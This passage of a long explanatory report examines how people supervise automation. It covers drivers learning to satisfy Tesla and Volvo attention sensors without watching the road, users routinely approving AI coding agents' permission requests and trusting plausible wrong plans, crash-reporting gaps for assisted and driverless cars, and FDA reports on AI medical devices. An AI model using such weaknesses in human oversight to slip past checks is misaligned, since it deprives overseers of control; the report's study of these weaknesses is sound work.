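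People also tire during ordinary driving, so experiments on supervision need to compare the two. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, found that vigilance declined more steeply with automation. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* studied people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. They felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and dozed off more often when supervising the car than when driving it themselves. Many drivers are already short of sleep, and steering apparently helps keep them awake.

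### A month with automatic steering

Field trials observe people on their own journeys, with less control than in a laboratory. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, has run several with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, volunteers near Boston used a 2017 Volvo for four weeks. The car had a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist, and cameras recorded what drivers did with their hands.

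After a month, the first ten drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist as they were at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed that group and added two more, for a total of 29 drivers. Volvo dealers had updated the software between the groups, though the researchers hadn't asked them to. The table gives the share of highway driving time people spent eating, handling a phone, pressing buttons or doing something similar.

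| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| After one update (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.7% |

Drivers in the first two groups were careful at first, and did fewer things besides driving when they used Pilot Assist than when they didn't. That caution wore off within weeks, and the last group never showed it. The last group used the automation far more, and its training had emphasized the benefits of the automation, while the earlier groups' training had emphasized the limits. Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the researchers couldn't attribute the differences to the software.

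The percentages are less precise than they look, because the ten drivers in the middle group used Pilot Assist for a total of only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks. One driver's long meal could change the result. Drivers also chose when to turn it on, and may have picked easy stretches of road where eating was less risky. Still, all three groups ended up more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, though the difference for the first group was small.

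A second trial examined how drivers respond when the car tries to keep them attentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot checked whether drivers were holding the steering wheel by sensing small turning forces on it. If it sensed none, it showed a flashing message, then added sounds. If the driver still didn't respond, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

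The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26 percent, to about one every three miles, but the rate of alerts that escalated fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore an alert before it escalated. Around the first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and drivers looked away from the road more. After an alert ended, they also let go of the wheel about a second sooner.

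The alerts worked in a narrow sense, since drivers responded to almost all of them before they escalated. But drivers were learning to satisfy the sensor, sometimes with a knee on the wheel, and the sensor was a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage alerts for which video showed the hands, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. This weakens the detection test from inside the product, because the car's own "hands on" records are weak evidence of whether anybody was watching the road.

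### Approving what an agent does

A driver must notice a hazard without being told when to look, but a software agent typically stops and requests approval before a risky step. This request acts as the alarm that Bainbridge recommended. However, people learn to dismiss an alarm that goes off hundreds of times for harmless actions.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may deserve approval. Changes in users' behavior with experience are more informative. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But over a similar range of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users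 interrupted also rose, from about 5 to 9 percent.

Approval becomes routine, and many experienced users drop it altogether, much as the Volvo drivers grew less cautious with use. But the rise in interruptions has no clear parallel in the car trials. Experienced programmers seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong instead of checking every step, which may be better supervision than approving each step out of habit. The figures don't show how many harmful actions the interruptions stopped or how many got through, so they can't settle whether it is better. The experienced users are also partly a self-selected group, since people who dislike the agent stop using it.

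Mistakes made while learning are also easier to catch and undo in programming than in email, because a programmer can run tests and restore yesterday's code. People stop checking an agent's work because it has done well, as Summer Yue's agent did on her test inbox.

People can approve a bad plan even when they take their time. In a 2025 experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 248 participants supervised an AI agent through simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit-card payments. The agent wrote a plan, and participants could take part in both planning and execution. Their involvement helped when the plan was good and they stepped in where necessary during execution, but they readily trusted plausible but wrong plans.

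*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who oversee agents, and one part of the argument fits them closely. Bainbridge wrote that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. If an agent reads 200 files before asking to delete one, its user can't retrace that work without losing the time the agent saved. Most users will therefore judge whether the request looks reasonable, as they did with the plausible plans.

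Offices also have no equivalent of the recurrent training that pilots receive. Airlines make pilots rehearse failures in simulators, although Casner and colleagues found that practice with puzzling instrument readings made no difference to how the pilots in their study coped. No one requires office workers to practice spotting an agent's mistakes.

### Better monitoring and better interfaces

Engineers can reasonably reply that much of this evidence describes badly designed supervision. Tesla's car had a camera facing the driver at the time of the trial, but Autopilot didn't use it to monitor attention. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, even if the driver keeps a knee on the wheel. Because their drivers learned the system's limits so quickly, Mueller and colleagues concluded that stricter limits should produce safer habits. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week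 to one in the fourth, although a single driver had 12 of the 16.

Cameras are also limited, because no product on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. The airline pilots whose minds wandered were sitting in front of their instruments, so a camera would probably have classified them as attentive.

The way people share control with the machine may matter as much as monitoring. Some cars switch off automatic steering when the driver turns the wheel, while Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners about what they would do in situations that would make most drivers nervous. Owners of cars whose automatic steering stays on were 40 to 48 percent less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Mueller suggested that drivers are reluctant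 to intervene if they then have to keep reactivating the system. These were stated intentions, and people who buy a Ford may differ in other ways from people who buy a Tesla, but the idea is easy to test.

Experimental evidence also supports leaving the last decision to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked a target and released a weapon under manual control, partial automation or full automation. With partial automation, the computer found the target but the pilot controlled the release. Both kinds of automation reduced tracking error compared with manual control, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Partial automation can therefore improve performance and preserve some attention, at least over a short experiment.

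The claim that automation helps drivers by reducing their workload has less support. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads, and found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partially automated driving. But drivers looked away from the road more and did more unrelated tasks when the driving was partially automated. Supervising may be as tiring as driving, or drivers may use any spare capacity on their phones. An average over many kinds of measurement can't show which explanation is right.

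Another approach is to let the person drive and have the machine keep watch, since people are bad at staying vigilant while they wait. Automatic emergency braking, for example, steps in only when a collision is close. Reagan and colleagues noted repeated findings that cars with such features have fewer crashes, while systems meant for comfort raise the concerns about attention described above. Both kinds add autonomy to a familiar product, but only the comfort systems depend on a person to watch the machine.

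### Taking the supervisor away

Neither simulator studies nor month-long road trials can show how many people get hurt. Volunteers in a simulator know that something will go wrong and that it can't injure them. The danger is real in a road trial, but 14 drivers will rarely experience a serious automation failure in a month, so researchers record where drivers look and what they do with their hands instead of counting crashes. Researchers can also learn little from a month-long trial about someone who has used the same system for five years without incident. The accuracy of the measurements is uncertain too. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tried a laboratory test of attention on the road because its accuracy there was unproven.

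People who supervise automation poorly can still be useful. Every pilot in the 747 simulator noticed the faulty altimeter and the failed airspeed readings without a warning system, although many then handled them badly. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would often fail without people who adapt to unplanned events. Records of human error also leave out most of the occasions when someone prevented an accident.

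Drivers' inattention can cancel out an improvement in an assisted car even while the drivers still make it safer. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 95 percent of them, so one goes uncorrected every 200,000 miles. An update then makes the mistakes ten times rarer, but drivers relax and catch only half, so one still goes uncorrected every 200,000 miles. If the company then removes the driver and changes nothing else, a mistake will go uncorrected every 100,000 miles, twice as often.

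A company can safely remove the driver if the system has become good enough by itself, or if the company adds something that does the driver's job, such as a second system that stops the car. It can't justify removing the driver just by showing that people supervise badly. A carmaker that keeps the driver can't assume that an update which reduces the software's errors will reduce crashes by the same amount. In both cases, the maker needs evidence about the car and its supervisor together, which a test of the software alone won't provide.

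## Crash records of assisted cars and driverless cars

Crash records come closest to allowing a direct comparison of the two routes, because NHTSA collects crash reports on assisted cars and driverless cars under the same order. However, the order requires many more reports on driverless cars, and it doesn't require any company to report how far its cars have driven.

### How a crash gets into the federal records

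Before 2021, manufacturers sent NHTSA routine injury reports once a quarter. According to Roach's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), these covered only cases in which somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect, and they didn't identify cars with automation. In 2021, NHTSA introduced a crash-reporting requirement called the Standing General Order, which now names about 100 manufacturers and operators. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), even a failed attempt to switch on the automation in the 30 seconds before a crash counts as use.

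The 30-second window covers crashes in which a driver grabbed the wheel too late, but also crashes in which the driver had been in full control for 25 seconds, so a report does not prove that the automation was at fault. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

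The reporting thresholds depend on the level of automation.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
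| Other property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |
| Smaller property damage | No report | Report the following month if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

A robotaxi operator therefore has to report a car that scrapes a lamppost, but a carmaker doesn't have to report the same crash by a customer using automatic steering. NHTSA treats the two differently because an automated driving system has more control over the vehicle.

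The current thresholds date from June 2025, when NHTSA relaxed the order. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, because its own staff often didn't follow up for several days. It also stopped collecting reports of crashes in which an assisted car was towed but nothing more serious happened, and of many minor crashes involving driverless cars. These changes reduce paperwork, but counts from before and after June 2025 cover different sets of crashes.

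A company has to report only crashes that it knows about. The operator of a driverless fleet usually learns of a crash quickly because its cars record and transmit a lot of data. Assisted cars mostly belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Even then, the owner may not mention that the automation was on. A carmaker whose cars have better data links can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are no safer.

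The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that Ford had no mechanism for learning of two reportable crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The board recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer automatically after a reportable crash.

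A company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do* (Kidd, 2024) reported in May 2024 that companies had redacted more than 80 percent of the written accounts for assisted cars. NHTSA's investigators can still read the full accounts, so redaction mainly prevents independent researchers from working out what went wrong.

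### Why a count is not a rate

NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and at most about 3,700 on driver assistance, although millions of cars have driver assistance and driverless fleets are small. Much of the difference comes from the thresholds for reporting a crash, and the rest means little without the number of miles each kind of car drove, so these counts alone don't show that driverless cars are more dangerous.

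IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) has the figures for a proper calculation. Researchers at the institute reviewed the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and events that weren't crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of those reportable crashes, 64 of them with no human supervising.

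Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human supervisor in that period and had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. IIHS put this at 68 percent below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles. Those human drivers covered 222 billion miles, so at that rate they had roughly 890,000 crashes. They crashed about three times as often per mile as Waymo's cars, but comparing raw counts would make them look almost 14,000 times as dangerous because they drove so many more miles.

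Zoox had only ten such crashes, including any under human supervision, but IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies don't voluntarily publish their driverless mileage. Depending on whether Zoox's cars had driven 20 million miles or 2 million, its rate could be 0.5 per million miles, better than Waymo's, or 5, worse than that of human drivers.

Incident counts can also mislead over time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated that American automated vehicles had 9.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, while their mileage grew 3.3-fold. The number of reported incidents therefore nearly doubled even though the rate fell. The fall in the rate is uncertain because the estimate of total mileage depends on a guess at Waymo's share. NHTSA also stopped collecting reports of many minor incidents halfway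 through 2025, which would lower the rate even if the cars drove as before.

### Does driver assistance prevent crashes?

The best studies of assisted cars use data other than the federal crash reports. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crashes in 17 states for otherwise similar cars with and without driver assistance. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, and Cicchino estimated their mileage from odometer readings. Many of them already had automatic emergency braking or a system that nudges a drifting car back into its lane, so she looked for a benefit beyond those simpler features.

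On highways, Nissan Rogues with driver assistance ran into the back of other vehicles 26 percent less often than Rogues with emergency braking alone (95 percent confidence interval: 0 to 45 percent). The difference was larger, at 43 percent, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would rarely use the system. Driver assistance can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explained much of the difference.

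Crashes in which the car left its lane followed the same pattern. They were 25 percent less common on highways for Rogues with driver assistance, 31 percent less common on slow roads, and 43 percent less common on highways in the dark. The larger difference in the dark suggested that headlights were responsible. IIHS (2024) reported that Rogues with driver assistance were more likely to have good headlights, because buyers who didn't choose a premium package got poor ones. If Cicchino had looked only at highways, she could easily have attributed the whole benefit to the steering software, when part of it came from the headlights.

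Among the BMWs, cars with driver assistance drifted out of their lane 11 percent less often than cars with only the simpler lane-keeping feature. The confidence interval ran from 32 percent less often to 17 percent more often, so the study couldn't distinguish a modest benefit from none. The study also lacked data on when drivers had the system on. If they used it for a fifth of their highway miles and it halved their crashes during those miles, their overall highway crash rate would fall by only 10 percent, which a study of this size could easily miss.

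In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, found a similar pattern in insurance claims for the same Nissan and BMW models. Nissans with emergency braking and collision warning had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding driver assistance didn't reduce claims further. BMWs with emergency braking had 13 percent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, had 25 percent fewer. Adding automatic steering again made no measurable difference. However, many claims come from parking lots and other places where nobody uses driver assistance, so a real benefit on highways might not show up in the data.

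Cars with years of crash data also have old software, and newer systems may do better. The Congressional Research Service described the research on Level 2 and Level 3 systems as mixed. For now, Cicchino's conclusion that driver assistance is a convenience feature seems right, but emergency braking cut rear-end crashes on highways by about half in her study.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

This research applies less clearly to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or FSD, because it steers on city streets as well as highways. Despite its name, the version Tesla sells to customers is a Level 2 system. NHTSA has opened two large investigations into it.

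The first investigation began in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or dust. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and NHTSA is examining whether the system detects when visibility is too poor for them and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, and estimated that 2.4 million cars were affected. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. NHTSA moved the case to its second stage, an engineering analysis, in March 2026.

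The file also shows that a serious crash can take months to reach the regulator. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. It later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash, so the seven-month gap doesn't by itself prove that Tesla broke the rule. But Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

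In July 2026 NHTSA was still collecting basic facts. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, the software version in each crash, and all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us." Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021. The mileage would let the agency calculate a crash rate for FSD, which it can't do from the crash reports alone.

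NHTSA opened the other investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025 after cars using FSD ran red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic, and it covered about 2.88 million vehicles, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). A car that runs a red light without hitting anyone never appears in the crash reports, though it may be only luck that nobody was crossing.

In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla recorded its automation as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance system. Because of redactions, the public cannot tell whether any of these drivers were to blame, as the driver in Texas apparently was, or whether they trusted a system that failed.

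Tesla says FSD makes driving far safer. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and Musk has used a chart to claim 85 percent fewer crashes. U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal disputed these figures in a June 2026 letter, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation.

Their most damaging objection is that Tesla compared different kinds of crash. For its own cars, it counted crashes that set off an airbag, but for other cars it counted crashes after which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder ones. If twice as many crashes ended with a tow truck as with an airbag, a Tesla exactly as safe as the average car would seem to crash half as often. Federal data on airbag crashes were available for a fairer comparison.

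Tesla also compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. Many older cars lack emergency braking, so any recent car would do well against them. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports that claims for Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 fell further as the cars combined more safety features. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), emergency braking alone reduced property-damage claims by 13 percent.

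There is also a dispute about how recently FSD must have been on for a crash to be attributed to it. Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on within the last five seconds before it, while the federal order uses 30 seconds and the visibility investigation uses 15. A five-second window leaves out a crash that FSD led to if the driver took control six seconds beforehand, while a long window attributes some drivers' mistakes to FSD. Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so Tesla's automatic count may miss some of them.

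These choices all tend to make Tesla look better, but correcting them wouldn't necessarily show that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. The U.S. Senate letter doesn't give a corrected rate, and nobody outside Tesla has the mileage data to calculate one.

### Waymo's record and Tesla's robotaxis

Waymo's driverless taxis have the best-documented crash record of any automated car. Early results from the company's own research team, covering 7.1 million miles up to 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a later study by the same team that covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction compared with human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. There was also a significant reduction in single-vehicle injury crashes.

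The IIHS study is more persuasive because its researchers don't work for Waymo. Besides the 68 percent overall reduction, they found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile and 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes. IIHS's announcement gave no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation from the 64 crashes gives a range of about 59 to 75 percent for the true overall reduction, if chance is the only source of error.

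The researchers' judgment about which crashes people would have reported to the police is another source of error. If they had wrongly excluded one crash for every two they counted, Waymo would have had 96, and the reduction would fall to 52 percent. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had missed more than two thirds of the qualifying crashes. Many human drivers fail to report crashes they should, which probably makes the human rate look lower than it is.

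Waymo's results differed widely between cities. Its crash rate was 76 percent below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent below in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent below in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4 percent higher. Its overall average could therefore change as it expands, even with the same software.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on the federal crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92 percent lower. Compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage,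 though it is a serious problem for Tesla's figures.

Liability claims partly measure how often Waymo is to blame for a crash, not just how often its cars crash. If a human driver runs into a stationary Waymo taxi, the claim will normally go to that driver's insurer. This may be why the reductions are larger than in the IIHS study. The mileage figures still came from Waymo.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. At that rate, the 200 million driverless miles that Waymo passed in February 2026 would produce about 2.2 deaths. A fleet with that death rate would have about a one-in-nine chance of driving that far without a death. Researchers will need data from many more miles to establish a reduction in deaths as confidently as the reduction in crashes.

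Some hazards hardly affect crash rates. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its taxis drove past stopped school buses. The two senators cited a report that five Waymo cars had blocked first responders during a shooting, which could lead to a death without any collision. They want NHTSA to collect reports of such incidents, traffic violations and sudden stops.

Much less is known about Tesla's robotaxis. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) described about a dozen cars at the launch in June 2025, each with a human observer in the front seat. By October 2026 there were about 1,000 vehicles, including the Cybercab. That month, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency began evaluating a petition over alleged speeding by the cars in active school zones. The evidence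 included three videos from social media but no crashes. Nobody can apply the Waymo calculation to these cars without published mileage, and Waymo's results are weak evidence of how safely another company's software drives.

### Obstacles to a fair comparison

No study has compared assisted and driverless cars under the same conditions, so the two sets of results don't establish that driverless cars are safer, though Waymo's may be.

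Assisted cars and driverless cars tend to drive on different roads. People use driver assistance mostly on highways, while Waymo's taxis work within particular cities. Interstates carried 26 percent of American traffic in 2021 but had only 10 percent of the crashes, so they had about two-thirds fewer crashes per mile than other roads. A driver-assistance system that had no effect would therefore seem to prevent about two-thirds of crashes if its maker compared interstate driving with the system to driving on other roads without it.

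An assisted car's crash record leaves out the mistakes that its driver caught. Waymo's record comes from cars without a human supervisor, but it is compared with the average for human drivers, which includes drunk and exhausted ones. A driverless car can beat that average and still be less safe than a careful driver whose car has automatic emergency braking.

The software also changed during the four years that IIHS studied. If a recent update introduced a fault, the fault could go unnoticed for some time among four years of good results. Researchers would need the miles driven on each version to detect it, and only the companies have those figures.

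Comparing types of crash instead of rates doesn't require mileage, so it works even for companies that keep theirs secret. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares, for instance, the share of driverless crashes that happen while turning with the share for human drivers. Such comparisons can reveal a particular weakness. But they can't show whether a company's cars are safe overall, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the shares unchanged.

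### Which cars crash less, and which are better observed

Waymo's cars very probably crash less than human drivers in the cities where researchers have compared them. Researchers have not found convincing evidence that Level 2 steering prevents crashes that emergency braking doesn't, nor have they shown that it causes more crashes. Because these studies use different baselines and only one driverless company publishes its mileage, they are stronger evidence that Waymo's cars are safe than that driverless cars in general are.

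The evidence on crash detection favors driverless cars more broadly. Their operators must report a wider range of crashes and are likely to know about them. The maker of an assisted car may not find out that the automation was on during a crash, even if someone went to hospital. This gap comes from private ownership, weak data links and the reporting order's higher thresholds for assisted cars, none of which affects how well the car drives.

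Even so, NHTSA has only partial information about driverless cars. It may know that a robotaxi company had ten crashes without knowing whether that is a good record. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets expand on a large scale.

When NHTSA sought to renew the order in 2026, it received 14 comments, many proposing changes, but decided in May to keep the order as it was. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a means of comparing companies. Yet five weeks later it asked Tesla for mileage by driving mode because it needed those figures to investigate a defect.

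## Adverse events and recalls after AI is added to medical devices

Manufacturers must send the FDA an adverse-event report when they learn that one of their devices may have killed or seriously injured someone, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have similar duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. None of them has to prove that the device was at fault or say how many patients it has treated, so the FDA can count possible harms but can't calculate a rate from the reports. The same limitation applies to reports about assisted cars.

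### A surgical navigation system gains AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. The new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The surgeon still moves the instruments, so this is a small step toward autonomy. But a surgeon who trusts a wrong position on the screen may cut dangerously close to the brain or a major artery.

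According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi before AI was added to the device. It has since received at least 100, which describe at least ten patients injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved errors about where the instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to an artery.

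| | Before AI (about 3 years) | After AI (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 8 | At least 100 |
| Reports per year | 2.7 | 25 |
| Injured patients | 1 | At least 10 |
| Injured patients per 100 reports | 12.5 | About 10 |

Reports per year rose about ninefold, far too much to be chance. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the timing of the injuries, though there were only 11. If they were equally likely in every year, the probability of so few in the first three years would be about 2 percent.

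Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that "no credible evidence" connects TruDi or its AI to any injury. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Integra is right that the reports can't prove the software caused an injury, but they can't rule it out either.

### What else could explain the increase

The most obvious alternative explanation is that surgeons used TruDi more. American surgeons perform over 250,000 sinus operations a year, according to *Microdebrider complications in sinus surgery*, but the number that involved TruDi is unknown. Depending on that number, the same reports could imply very different rates of adverse events.

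| Operations per year before AI | Operations per year after AI | Reports per 1,000 operations before | Reports per 1,000 operations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

The reporting rate fell slightly after the update in the first row and rose ninefold in the last. Tenfold growth is possible for a product that started from nothing in about 2018, and 10,000 operations would still be 4 percent of the national total.

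Reporting habits may have changed too. Both stroke patients sued, and a lawsuit can alert a manufacturer to an injury it then has to report. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The law firm Morgan & Morgan advertises for TruDi clients, so the number of reports could keep rising even if the software has improved.

Similar accidents happen without AI. *Image-Guided Surgical Device Failures in Functional Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) found 1,873 reports on sinus navigation systems from 2016 to 2020, before TruDi had any AI. The most common malfunction was imprecision, and the most common injury was leaking cerebrospinal fluid. Patients were harmed in 2.9 percent of those reports, compared with about 10 percent of TruDi's. AI may not explain the difference, because TruDi's share was no lower before the update, and a maker that reports every minor malfunction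 will have a smaller share of reports involving harm.

Some evidence makes the patients' allegations plausible. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) found that the odds of a fluid leak were 16.5 times higher when the reported problem was imprecision than when it was another device fault. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 3.7 to 74, because it rests on only 14 leaks. If the AI did make TruDi less precise, one would expect more injuries of this kind.

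The lawsuits haven't settled the matter. One alleges that Acclarent accepted 80 percent accuracy as its goal for some of the new features, but a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. The figure is also hard to interpret unless we know what counted as an error. According to the suits, the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both stroke patients. That makes it harder to separate the software's effect from anything else the operations had in common.

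Acclarent, which announced TruDi's AI, denies the allegations and says that it only distributed the device and did not design or manufacture it. The case may weaken the argument that a person injured by a familiar product knows whom to sue, since TruDi has been on sale since about 2018.

### What would settle it

The most useful missing figure is the number of TruDi operations each month, broken down by software version and whether the surgeon used the AI features. Researchers could then compare injury rates at the same hospitals before and after the update. They would also need rates for other navigation systems over the same years, in case surgeons had become more likely to report injuries.

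Serious injuries are rare, so detecting an increase would take many operations. If one operation in 1,000 causes a serious injury and the AI doubles that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 operations with each version of the device to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No single hospital could supply that many, though a national registry might.

A laboratory test would be quicker. If the system stores its scans and instrument positions, engineers could run the same operations through the old and new software and measure how far each version's guidance was from the patient's true anatomy. This would show whether the AI made the guidance worse, but not whether surgeons acted on the errors.

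### Reports on AI devices as a class

The FDA had listed 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Reuters checked an earlier list of 1,357 devices and found at least 1,401 reports about them from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of the reports, or 8 percent, mention software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest may concern ordinary hardware faults, but a doctor may not know that an algorithm produced a wrong reading.

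Sixteen of the reports concerned Medtronic heart monitors that had allegedly failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one event. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed, but declined to explain each case fully. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 16 reports involved an event the device missed.

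*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 adverse event reports for AI devices, filed from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98 percent of the reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. The two products with the most reports were a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Their makers may simply report more diligently, so the counts don't show that these products are the most dangerous. The only two reports classified as deaths involved the glucose monitor, and both deaths were apparently unrelated to it.

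The reports were also missing more information than reports on other devices. Of these reports, 73 percent did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent for devices generally. None gave the location of the event, which matters for AI because a program trained on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's.

Babic and colleagues pointed out that the FDA's idea of a malfunction fits AI badly. Suppose a scan reader finds 90 percent of tumors when a hospital installs it and 80 percent three years later, because the patients have changed. Radiologists miss tumors too, so no single missed tumor looks like a device malfunction, and the decline may go unreported. Adverse-event reports are therefore better at detecting sudden physical accidents, such as a punctured skull, than a gradual loss of accuracy, whichever route the product took to market.

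### Recalls

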